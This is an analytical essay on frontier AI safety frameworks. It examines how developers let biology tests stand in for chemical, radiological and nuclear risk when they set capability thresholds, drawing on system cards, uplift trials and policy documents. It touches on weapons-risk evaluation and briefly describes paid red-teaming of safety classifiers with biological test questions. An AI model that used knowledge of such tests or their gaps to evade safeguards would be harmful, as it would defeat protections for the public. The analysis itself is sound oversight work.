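# When one risk domain stands in for another in AI capability thresholds

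## What does it mean for one risk domain to stand in for another?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer ties the safeguards on its most capable models to what those models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI issued early versions in late 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write such policies around the time of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that helped develop the idea, counts twelve published policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies began as voluntary promises but now carry legal weight in the EU and California, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators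 a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

A hazard domain is one kind of danger that a developer tests, or could test, separately, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Frameworks often put several hazard domains into a bundled category, such as "biological and chemical", with one threshold and one verdict for the whole group. Testing every domain in the group takes time and specialists, so a developer may test one closely and apply the result to the others. The tested domain then stands in for the rest. Whether it can do so depends on how abilities in the different domains rise and fall together in real models, which a policy's wording cannot settle.

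### How a framework works

Under a framework, the developer models the threats, sets capability thresholds, evaluates its models against them, and applies safeguards when a model reaches one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists these components in much the same order in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

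A threat model describes who could use an AI system to cause which severe harm, and how. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to the help an attacker would need, or start from what models can do and project how someone might misuse those capabilities. Good threat modelling usually combines the two, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

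The capability threshold is the described level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines it as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs before it could open one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches "High" biological and chemical capability when it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A further threshold, "Critical", covers novel threats and models that could do the work without a human. The OpenAI text is dated April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way by August 2026.

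Whether a model gives "meaningful help" depends on what it is compared with. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the other tools available to them. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google uses a baseline without generative AI, and Amazon uses whatever research and tools are public at the time. The same model's uplift can differ considerably between these baselines, because uplift over a fixed early baseline includes everything AI has added since then, while uplift over a moving one includes only the latest step. The Frontier Model Forum warns that moving baselines could allow "risk creep", in which many models each add a little uplift but none adds enough to cross a threshold.

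Developers rely on stand-ins when they evaluate a model, because they can't let a novice build a weapon to see whether the model helps. Instead, they test something related and infer the risk from the results. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that it fixes in advance as signs that a model may have reached the real threshold. An internal group of company leaders then weighs the scores together with other evidence and decides that the model has crossed the threshold, decides that it hasn't, or asks for deeper study. Using a biology score to judge biological risk therefore already requires an inference from the test to what an attacker could do with the model, and using the same score to judge chemical risk requires a second inference.

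The safeguards fall into two broad kinds. Some keep users from getting dangerous help, for instance by training the model to refuse and by monitoring how people use it. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. At its High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse to be in place before external release. At its Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

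### What the four letters of CBRN cover

The most common large bundle is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) give working definitions in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Chemical weapons harm the body through a substance's toxic effects. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins from them, to cause disease, death or contamination. Radiological weapons cause damage through ionising radiation or radioactive contamination. Nuclear weapons release energy from fission or fusion, producing blast, heat and radiation.

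An attacker in any of the four needs knowledge, practical skill, materials and equipment, but the hardest of these to obtain varies by domain. For novices working with biology, it may be hands-on laboratory skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) uses this skill as its example of a "bottleneck", a barrier whose removal would make severe harm achievable. OpenAI notes that basic nuclear weapon design information is public, but that the expertise needed for a working weapon is considerable and classified, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Chemical weapons require controlled ingredients and skill in making and handling dangerous substances. Radiological weapons depend heavily on access to strong radioactive sources, which governments license and track.

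A language model does not relax all these limits equally, which matters for any inference between domains. It can supply knowledge directly and, to some extent, coach someone through a practical procedure, but it cannot supply fissile material. The same difference in scientific knowledge between two models could therefore change a novice's prospects in one domain and barely change them in another.

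The study by Gupta and colleagues gives a sense of how much the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains differ. It tested people with some technical education but no expertise, and the researchers had to define that population separately for each domain. Participants needed a college-level course in chemistry or a related subject for the chemical part, one in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science for the biological part, and one that touched on radiation for the radiological part. The nuclear part had no minimum. Chemistry and biology shared one list of attack stages, while the other two domains each had their own. This suggests that chemistry and biology are more alike than biology and nuclear physics, though a shared list of stages does not mean that the same skill is enough for each stage.

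Developers bundle the domains differently. In METR's comparison, the policies of G42 and Magic name only biological threats, those of OpenAI and Meta combine biological and chemical threats, and those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon combine all four chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains. OpenAI uses two different bundles. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal obligations, has a CBRN category, whereas its Preparedness Framework tracks only biological and chemical capability and treats nuclear and radiological capability as a subject for research.

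### How developers test for dangerous capability

Four kinds of evaluation recur in these policies and in the reports on particular models.

- **Question sets**, or benchmarks, put fixed questions to a model and score the answers. They are quick to run and easy to repeat, and one set can span several domains: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has questions relevant to biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.
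- **Agent tasks** give the model tools and a goal and measure whether it gets there. Examples are repairing real software and solving "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system.
- **Expert red-teaming** has specialists probe the model for dangerous help, as an attacker might. It can prove that a failure exists, but it does not measure how much the model would help a typical user.
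- **Controlled uplift trials** give some people access to the model and others only ordinary tools, and compare how well the two groups do.

Gupta and colleagues' trial shows what the last of these involves. One group made plans with only a search engine on the first day, then revised them with the model on the second. Another group planned without the model and then stopped, and a third had the model from the start. Subject experts scored the plans without knowing which group had produced them. This design measures separately how much the model helps people make a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. Unlike a question set, it needs recruits and expert graders for every domain it covers.

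That difference in effort affects how developers test their models. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough sequence in which developers start with comparisons that take little effort, test particular bottlenecks if the comparisons are inconclusive, and simulate a whole threat last, though in practice the steps overlap. The strongest evidence takes the most effort to collect, and a developer that wanted it for every hazard domain would have to repeat that effort in each domain for every new model.

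### Three kinds of stand-in

In the simplest kind of substitution, a developer tests one domain in a category and applies the result to the whole category. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and treats them as indicators for its entire "biological and chemical" category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety report on a model the company tested on life-science research. Its contents list eight evaluations under "Biological and Chemical", all of them on biology subjects such as virology and protein function. The report also has a section on medicinal chemistry, but places it among the tests of beneficial capabilities. A developer can therefore measure a model's chemistry for one purpose and still rely on biology to judge the chemical hazard.

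A field that is easy to test can also stand in for fields that are hard to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in key areas, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. AI research resembles the other fields less closely than biology resembles chemistry. Much of it consists of writing and running code, while progress in energy or robotics also requires physical experiments. Using AI research as a stand-in relies mostly on the expectation that models will automate it before they automate the other fields.

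General ability can also stand in for every hazard domain at once. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tests of mathematics, scientific understanding and problem-solving that correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields, so that developers can draw conclusions about high-risk domains without testing all of them exhaustively. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that its developer has already judged safe, the developer may stop testing. Google uses general benchmarks more narrowly, to help decide whether a later version of a model has changed enough to need another full assessment, and it may add light tests in the hazard domains. The Forum also warns that two models can perform alike on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for a threat.

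### Triggers and clearances

An evaluation can end in a trigger or a clearance, and using one risk domain to stand in for another needs a different justification in each case. A trigger is a finding that a model has reached the threshold, or that the developer cannot rule this out, so the safeguards become mandatory. A clearance is a finding that the model has not reached the threshold, so the framework does not require them.

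A developer can activate safeguards without being certain that a model has reached a capability threshold. In *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report on a product that carries out tasks for its user, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the launch as High in the biological and chemical domain as a precaution, and activated the safeguards. Evidence can also build up until a developer is confident that a model has met a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. An earlier assessment had found only that it might meet it.

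Clearing a model requires evidence that a capability is absent, which is harder to get than evidence that it is present. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. Although the company had tested this domain directly, it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

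Suppose a developer tests only biology and applies the result to chemistry. If the model reaches the biological threshold, the safeguards cover chemistry too, and the main harm from a mistaken inference is some unneeded restrictions on chemists. If the model stays below the threshold, the framework requires no safeguards for chemistry, even though the evidence may include nothing about chemistry. If the model's chemical ability is already dangerous, the biology result may not reveal it. When does the inference from a tested domain to an untested one hold, and what goes wrong when it doesn't?

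## Which frameworks use a stand-in, and what reasons do they give?

In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats but uses biological evaluations as the "indicators for High and Critical capabilities for the category". Biology therefore stands in for chemistry. Anthropic's policy has no such written rule for weapons, though its recent tests follow much the same pattern. The policy does have a written rule that lets AI research stand in for other fields of research.

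Google, Microsoft and Amazon put all four CBRN domains under one threshold, as METR's comparison showed. A developer can still test every domain under a shared threshold, so sharing one does not by itself make one domain a stand-in for the others. Gupta and colleagues showed that such testing is possible by running a trial with separate parts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

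Developers give four main reasons for testing some domains and not others: one domain could cause more harm, knowledge is the main obstacle in some domains and materials in others, some domains are easier to test, or the information a test would need is classified. Each reason can justify focusing tests on one domain, but it may not justify assuming that the results apply to another. Developers rarely distinguish between the two.

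### Biology could do the most harm

Severity is the only reason OpenAI gives in its footnote. Its framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A biological attack can more easily reach that threshold than a chemical one because a disease can spread from person to person after the attack, while a chemical release cannot. If a developer can test only one of the two domains closely, it makes sense to choose the one where a missed capability would lead to more deaths. But this is no reason to expect a model's chemistry capabilities to improve as fast as its biology capabilities.

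The gap matters because a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can help a novice create known "biological or chemical" threats. A model that could help with a chemical weapon but not a biological one would meet that definition, yet the footnote provides no routine test that would detect this. A worrying chemical result from expert red-teaming could still count, because the final decision rests on all the evidence, but someone would first have to look for it.

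OpenAI's Critical threshold is mostly about biology, so a biology test is hardly a stand-in at this level. The definition's example of a novel threat is biological, and its clause on work without human involvement covers only biological threats.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a longer version of the severity argument. Anthropic prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic because the damage would be so large that even rare attempts add up to substantial expected harm. It considers chemical weapons less likely to allow AI-attributable harm on that scale. An attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give others a chance to detect the campaign before then. That may well be right, but the early warning would consist of actual attacks. Anthropic says it will keep examining chemical threats.

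OpenAI reasons similarly about radiological and nuclear weapons, neither of which it tracks for capability. It calls the two risks "related but distinct" and gives priority to nuclear research because it judges nuclear risks likely to be much more severe. It says this research also informs its radiological work. The handling of radiological risk thus depends on nuclear research much as the handling of chemical risk depends on biological tests, except that OpenAI does not regularly test nuclear capability either.

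Developers may also leave a domain out of a framework because they judge its harms not severe enough. OpenAI took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and now handles them through usage rules and monitoring. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the core threats in its risk reports, although it tests its models' cyber abilities and restricts their use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz found the omission odd. Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thought a developer has to deal with them in practice.

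### Knowledge helps more with some weapons than others

Anthropic used to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks but now assesses only chemical and biological ones ("CB"). In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic explains that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more than that of radiological and nuclear ones, which are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". It describes the narrower focus as a choice "for the time being".

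The difficulty of getting materials is a better reason than severity for leaving a domain untested, because it doesn't require a model's capabilities in different domains to improve together. If a model's knowledge of nuclear physics improves but an attacker still can't get fissile material, a developer that tested only biology will have missed the improvement, but the risk won't have increased much. The argument depends on controls on materials continuing to work and on the model not helping anyone get around them. It also applies only to individuals and small groups, because a government that already has the materials could still be held back by a lack of knowledge.

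For chemistry, however, the same reason supports measuring a model's ability. Anthropic keeps chemical weapons in the category because knowledge matters there, so that ability could make a real difference to an attacker. The company's severity argument is a reason to measure biology first, and it has mostly prioritized biology in its recent tests.

### Some of the information is secret

OpenAI's main reason for making nuclear and radiological capability a research subject is that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The company tracks a category only if, among other conditions, there is a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the capability. A developer that can't see the classified information cannot easily write a test that distinguishes a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, and it can't publish much about what it finds.

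OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building nuclear and radiological weapons, and it tests whether they do. A model that passes these tests may still have the knowledge to help, which matters if someone gets past the refusals. If research finds a dangerous nuclear capability, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. Anthropic also works with the government on nuclear risk, through the Department of Energy.

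Secrecy explains why a company cannot test nuclear capability thoroughly by itself, but it is a weaker explanation for radiological weapons. OpenAI describes the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon as classified. It gives no similar explanation for radiological weapons, which it also moved into the research category.

### Some domains are easier to test

Anthropic has a written rule that it tests only AI research as a stand-in for a whole group of research fields. One reason is ease of assessment. Anthropic also says that AI research "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

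These reasons amount to a claim about which domain reaches its threshold first as models improve. If AI research always reaches its threshold first, a model that can't yet automate it can't automate robotics or weapons research either, and one test is enough. When Anthropic introduced an AI research threshold in October 2024, it wrote that the ability to automate AI research might serve as an early warning for automation in other fields. This reason is much more useful than severity because it implies a prediction about the untested domains.

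Anthropic's prediction has some support. For its August report, Anthropic asked people in other fields how much AI was helping them. One interviewee estimated that it sped up robotics research by about 10%, and people in biotechnology reported little effect on development times, mostly because physical work still limits the pace. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. However, these figures come from different people using different methods, and one interview is weak evidence about robotics as a whole.

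The rule's wording is another weakness. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated AI research. Both conditions concern AI, so a model that transformed weapons research but remained an ordinary AI researcher would fit the threshold's general description without meeting either condition. The definition therefore assumes the order of crossing, and no result under these conditions could show that the order was wrong.

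Developers also use general ability to decide which safeguards a new model needs because it is easier to test. Since it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has required its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. It compares models by their scores on automated tests, and saves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the outcome could still change which safeguards apply. This is sensible for deciding when to trigger safeguards, since a trial on a stronger model could at most confirm that it needs the ones it already has. In the February report, the column for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore contains Opus 4's results for the two tests that needed human participants.

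Microsoft similarly uses benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and tool use, which it calls leading indicators, to decide whether a model needs a deeper assessment in the hazard domains. Low scores can also exempt a model from that assessment, so the link between general and dangerous ability matters more here.

Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, shows how a general score can understate a change in one area. On Anthropic's index of general capability it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimated to be about a month of progress. On a test of diagnosing past problems from Anthropic's own work, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had deliberately built Model 2 without many general skills because it needed the model for internal tasks. Specialising a model in this way weakens the link between its general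 score and its score in any one domain.

Ease of testing can also lead a developer to split a category. In 2025 OpenAI divided its "Model Autonomy" category into self-improvement, which it now tracks, and two research categories: acting for long periods without human direction, and surviving and replicating independently. OpenAI said it separated self-improvement because the risk is distinct and so are the evaluations that measure it. The second reason would also apply to chemistry and biology, since a virology test contains little chemistry. OpenAI could reply that chemical and biological attacks are similar threats that call for the same safeguards, while the parts of autonomy are not. At the High level, for instance, self-improvement requires protection against theft but not the safeguards against misuse that biology and chemistry require. The similarity between chemical and biological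 threats is a good reason to use one set of safeguards for both, but it doesn't show that one set of tests is enough.

### What Anthropic tested

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, provide the clearest evidence of how a bundled category works in practice. Anthropic's are unusually detailed about who tested what. The table shows the tests in the chemical and biological category for three recent models.

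| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Outside organisations involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One uplift trial and one round of expert red-teaming, both from Opus 4; three sets of automated tests | None in the results table | Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science, FutureHouse |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five automated tests | No dedicated red-teaming | Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science, the Center for AI Safety, Dyno Therapeutics |
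| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Red-teaming and uplift trials; an exercise for biologists; five automated tests | Red-teaming and uplift trials; no automated tests | Frontier Design Group, Dyno Therapeutics, outside experts |

Most of the outside organisations wrote or graded tests, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, whose listed evaluations are all in biology, has a similar profile.

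The title of the results table for Opus 4.6 refers to measurements of "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but all five rows are about biology. In the summary of the same report, Anthropic writes that evaluations show the model has "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge". That may be true, since a model this strong in biology probably knows some chemistry too, but the table includes no chemistry results to support it.

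In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic states that it did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons, and that it monitors for chemical risks and blocks the most serious chemical weapons content. It also skipped human-run biology tests because it had concluded that the model did not surpass Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly beat it on some (for example, 0.59 to 0.56 on a set of virology questions), but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in the domain overall.

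The lack of chemistry testing matters more at the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers help with known weapons, and the higher one covers help with novel weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether its recent models have crossed the lower threshold, so it treats them as if they had, and the resulting safeguards cover chemistry regardless of what a chemistry test would have found. It judged that Opus 5 had not crossed the higher threshold for either chemical or biological weapons, although it had tested the model only in biology and relied on the comparison with Mythos 5 for chemistry.

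Mythos 5.1 received more attention. Anthropic reports in its system card that experts probed the model on both biological and chemical weapons and scored how much it helped them. Two chemistry experts rated it as equal to Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a score of 0. The biology experts gave it a median score of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The chemistry ratings are weak support for any verdict because the three experts disagreed so much, and Anthropic had no automated chemistry tests to supplement them.

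Mowshowitz titled one section of the August commentary "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production", which describes the category fairly. On the launch page for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology and does not mention chemistry.

### One route to a novel weapon

A developer can also use a stand-in within a single threshold, by choosing one route to a disaster and testing only that. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The February report had described the danger broadly, as moderately resourced attackers, possibly with expert backing, creating and using novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A model crosses the revised threshold if it can replace scarce human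 experts, meaning that a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require hiring one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The revision widens the threshold to include weapons whose consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the February description required far worse. But it leaves out models that increase the danger without replacing scarce experts. A model might, for instance, help many moderately skilled teams a little, or suggest an approach that needs no rare specialist. Mowshowitz accepted expert replacement as a reasonable main scenario but worried about "looking only at that path".

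Mowshowitz also expected the exact wording to matter less than it might seem. If a leading developer had a model that was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, Mowshowitz thought the developer would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos 5.1, restricting access to some of the model's advanced biology capabilities even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. Conversely, Mowshowitz thought a developer would probably change a threshold if its model crossed it in a way that looked harmless.

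The new wording makes little difference to what Anthropic tests in chemistry. Anthropic already assumes that its strongest models can help with known weapons, so its assessment concentrates on expert-level help, as MCNAIR noted in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict. The two automated tests for novel weapons both involve biological sequences. The severity bar may also make the chemical half of the threshold almost impossible to cross. Anthropic argues that chemical attacks reach catastrophic scale only when there are many of them, and if so, few chemical weapons could have consequences like those of a pandemic.

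### What the law asks for

Neither of the main laws behind these frameworks clearly requires a separate test for each kind of weapon. The EU's code of practice lists CBRN risk as one of the systemic risks that developers must assess, and California's SB 53 names the four kinds of weapon together in its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers have to address the group, but the wording gives them considerable freedom in deciding how.

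OpenAI uses that freedom in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework restores radiological and nuclear weapons to the CBRN category, but OpenAI again prioritizes biological evaluations on grounds of severity and repeats that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It sorts models into three tiers of CBRN capability, none of which mentions radiological or nuclear weapons. The upper two tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. The legal document therefore adds no tests for the weapons it restores to the category.

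The severity argument is also weaker in the governance framework than in the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Many chemical attacks would meet the lower, legal threshold but not OpenAI's own. Biology is still more dangerous in the worst cases, but a company that must account for any incident with more than 50 deaths has less reason to treat chemistry as secondary. OpenAI gives the same justification in both documents without adjusting it for the different thresholds.

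Harmful manipulation is a similar case. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework, but the governance framework includes manipulation as one of four categories. The company calls its approach exploratory, sets no capability tiers, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A law can therefore add a domain to a developer's list without causing the developer to test models for it. A regulator could ask for testing, and might reasonably start with chemistry, where tests need no classified information.

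### Do developers show that the domains move together?

None of the four reasons is evidence that a model's abilities in different domains rise together. Such evidence matters most for OpenAI's footnote, which makes biology results the indicators for chemistry. In its two frameworks, OpenAI neither compares biology and chemistry scores across models nor argues that biology will reach its threshold first. OpenAI may have internal data, but it has published only the severity argument.

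Anthropic comes closest to justifying a stand-in when it explains, in the Opus 5 system card, why it tests models on designing biological sequences. It calls such design "a common upstream input to many threat pathways", so an advance in it raises the risk along all of them. This is a good reason to use one test for several dangers, because a model that lacks a skill they all depend on should struggle with each of them. Anthropic calls the skill necessary but not sufficient. However, its examples are all biological. The argument supports using one biology test for several biological threats, but it doesn't extend to ordinary chemical weapons, which an attacker could make without designing a biological sequence.

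Anthropic's reasons for clearing Mythos 5.1 could support a more general argument. Anthropic found the model weak at generating new ideas, poor at strategic judgment and prone to mistakes that only an expert would catch. These weaknesses are not specific to biology. A model with poor judgment in virology probably has poor judgment in chemistry too, and if so, a clearance based on biology is safer than it looks. This argument works only while the general weaknesses remain. Once a model no longer has them, its knowledge of each domain will matter more, and the developer will need to have measured it.

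The tests of Mythos 5.2 include the same kind of exercise in two different fields, which is rare in these documents. According to results Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in an exercise on rare earths. These figures suggest that the model was about equally useful in both. But they are participants' own estimates of what they could have done alone, and they don't show whether abilities in the two fields improve at the same pace.

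The expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 cover biological and chemical weapons directly and compare the model with its predecessor. In biology, the red-teamers who had tried both models rated the new one as equal or lower, and two of the chemistry experts rated it as equal. Ratings changed little in either domain, so the comparison can't show whether the two change together. To find out, a developer would need chemistry scores for a series of models whose biology scores differ widely. Anthropic has repeated several automated tests from model to model, but all of them are in biology.

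## What can a result in one domain prove about the whole category?

OpenAI's High threshold covers help with biological or chemical threats, so a positive result in either domain is enough to trigger the safeguards for both. A biology result above the threshold would put a model in the category even if its abilities in biology and chemistry were completely unrelated.

A negative result proves much less. A model is below the threshold only if it is below it in both domains, and a biology test measures just one of them. If a category covers all four CBRN domains, one positive finding is enough to trigger the threshold, but clearing the category takes a negative finding in each domain. A developer can clear it with fewer tests only by assuming that a model able to help with the untested weapons would also have scored high in the tested domain.

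### Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

In May 2025 Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Models at the threshold needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Models below it could keep the baseline safeguards, ASL-2.

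Under the policy, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 after a full assessment only if it showed that the model was "sufficiently below" the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial in biology. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, with the results that Anthropic reported in the models' system card:

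| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic's threat analysis had set the acceptable level at 2.8 times or less, and the level of significant additional risk at 5 times or more. Both models were therefore within the acceptable level, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, whose result it considered too close to the limit. It later called this decision precautionary.

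The caution was reasonable, given how small the groups were. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have reached the threshold of 2.8 times. For Sonnet 4 to reach it, the control group would have had to average only 15%.

The other biology evidence on Sonnet 4 was less reassuring. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic decided that a score below 50% would rule out the danger, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything in between would call for more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so neither task ruled out the danger. The uplift trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the conclusion, partly because Deloitte's experts had found the model clearly weaker than Opus 4.

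None of these tests covered chemistry. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For radiological and nuclear weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it. Anthropic doesn't publish those results.

The lack of chemistry tests didn't affect the decision on Opus 4, because Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger in biology, and that was enough to require ASL-3 for the whole category. It mattered a good deal for Sonnet 4, which kept its ASL-2 safeguards for all four kinds of weapon even though the published evidence supports the clearance only in biology. Anthropic described the finding more narrowly than it applied it, writing that Sonnet 4 was below the thresholds of concern for "ASL-3 bioweapons-related capabilities".

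Under the policy, a clearance required a compelling case that no threat left out of the evaluations posed a substantial risk. A low score in biology alone would not have met this requirement. Anthropic could have met it with its partners' findings or with an argument that chemical weapons are much less dangerous than biological ones.

Few developers had even this much evidence at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, lists Anthropic as the only one to have reported such a trial.

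### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, on weaker evidence. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company's previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the new one was slightly better. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but OpenAI believed that several together could carry a model over the threshold.

All seven evaluations listed under "Biological and Chemical" were about biology. Chemistry experts took part in one of them, but its scenarios were biological. The High rating still triggered safeguards for both domains, as the category allows. It did not extend to other categories. OpenAI tested the model's cyber abilities separately, found them comparable to those of its earlier model o3, and left cybersecurity below High.

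OpenAI also notes that its evaluations are a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. Even within a single domain, a trigger is therefore stronger evidence than a clearance, since a model that fell short of the threshold might have reached it with better prompting. The main exception is an inflated score, which can produce a false trigger. ChatGPT agent, for example, could browse the internet, so it might find an answer online without having the ability that the question was meant to test.

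A clearance is even weaker when it rests on a small study, because a small study can miss a real effect. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) discusses two early studies in which people with access to a language model did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people with a search engine. It warns against treating such findings as definitive, since the studies were few and narrow and later models might do better.

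Researchers also disagree about how strict the standard for a clearance should be. Many assessments assume that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. Part of their evidence is that a terrorist carried out complex chemical syntheses, so they use chemistry to support a conclusion about biology. If they are right, a low score on a written plan is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic was also unsure how much tacit knowledge matters, and said that some of the experts it surveyed thought its importance might be overstated.

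### What a trigger leaves open

After a model triggers one threshold, its developer still has to rule out the next, and the tests used to do so may cover only biology, as they did for Opus 5. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that moved to ASL-3 needed a follow-up assessment to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. Anthropic did this assessment for Opus 4 and found the model substantially below the ASL-4 threshold for CBRN weapons. Both automated tests used for that finding were in biology.

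The safeguards that follow a trigger may also fit the tested domain better than the others. Under ASL-3, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous content, and pays outside hackers to look for ways around them. According to Anthropic's February report, the hackers test the classifiers with eight harmful questions, all of them biological. A technique that defeats the classifiers on biology may well defeat them on chemistry too, so finding it would alert the company to both problems. But if the classifiers block the eight questions, that is weak evidence that they would block chemical ones. Anthropic narrowed its response in a similar way in the system card for Mythos 5.1, where it reached a joint verdict on chemical and biological weapons and responded with what it called "biological safeguards".

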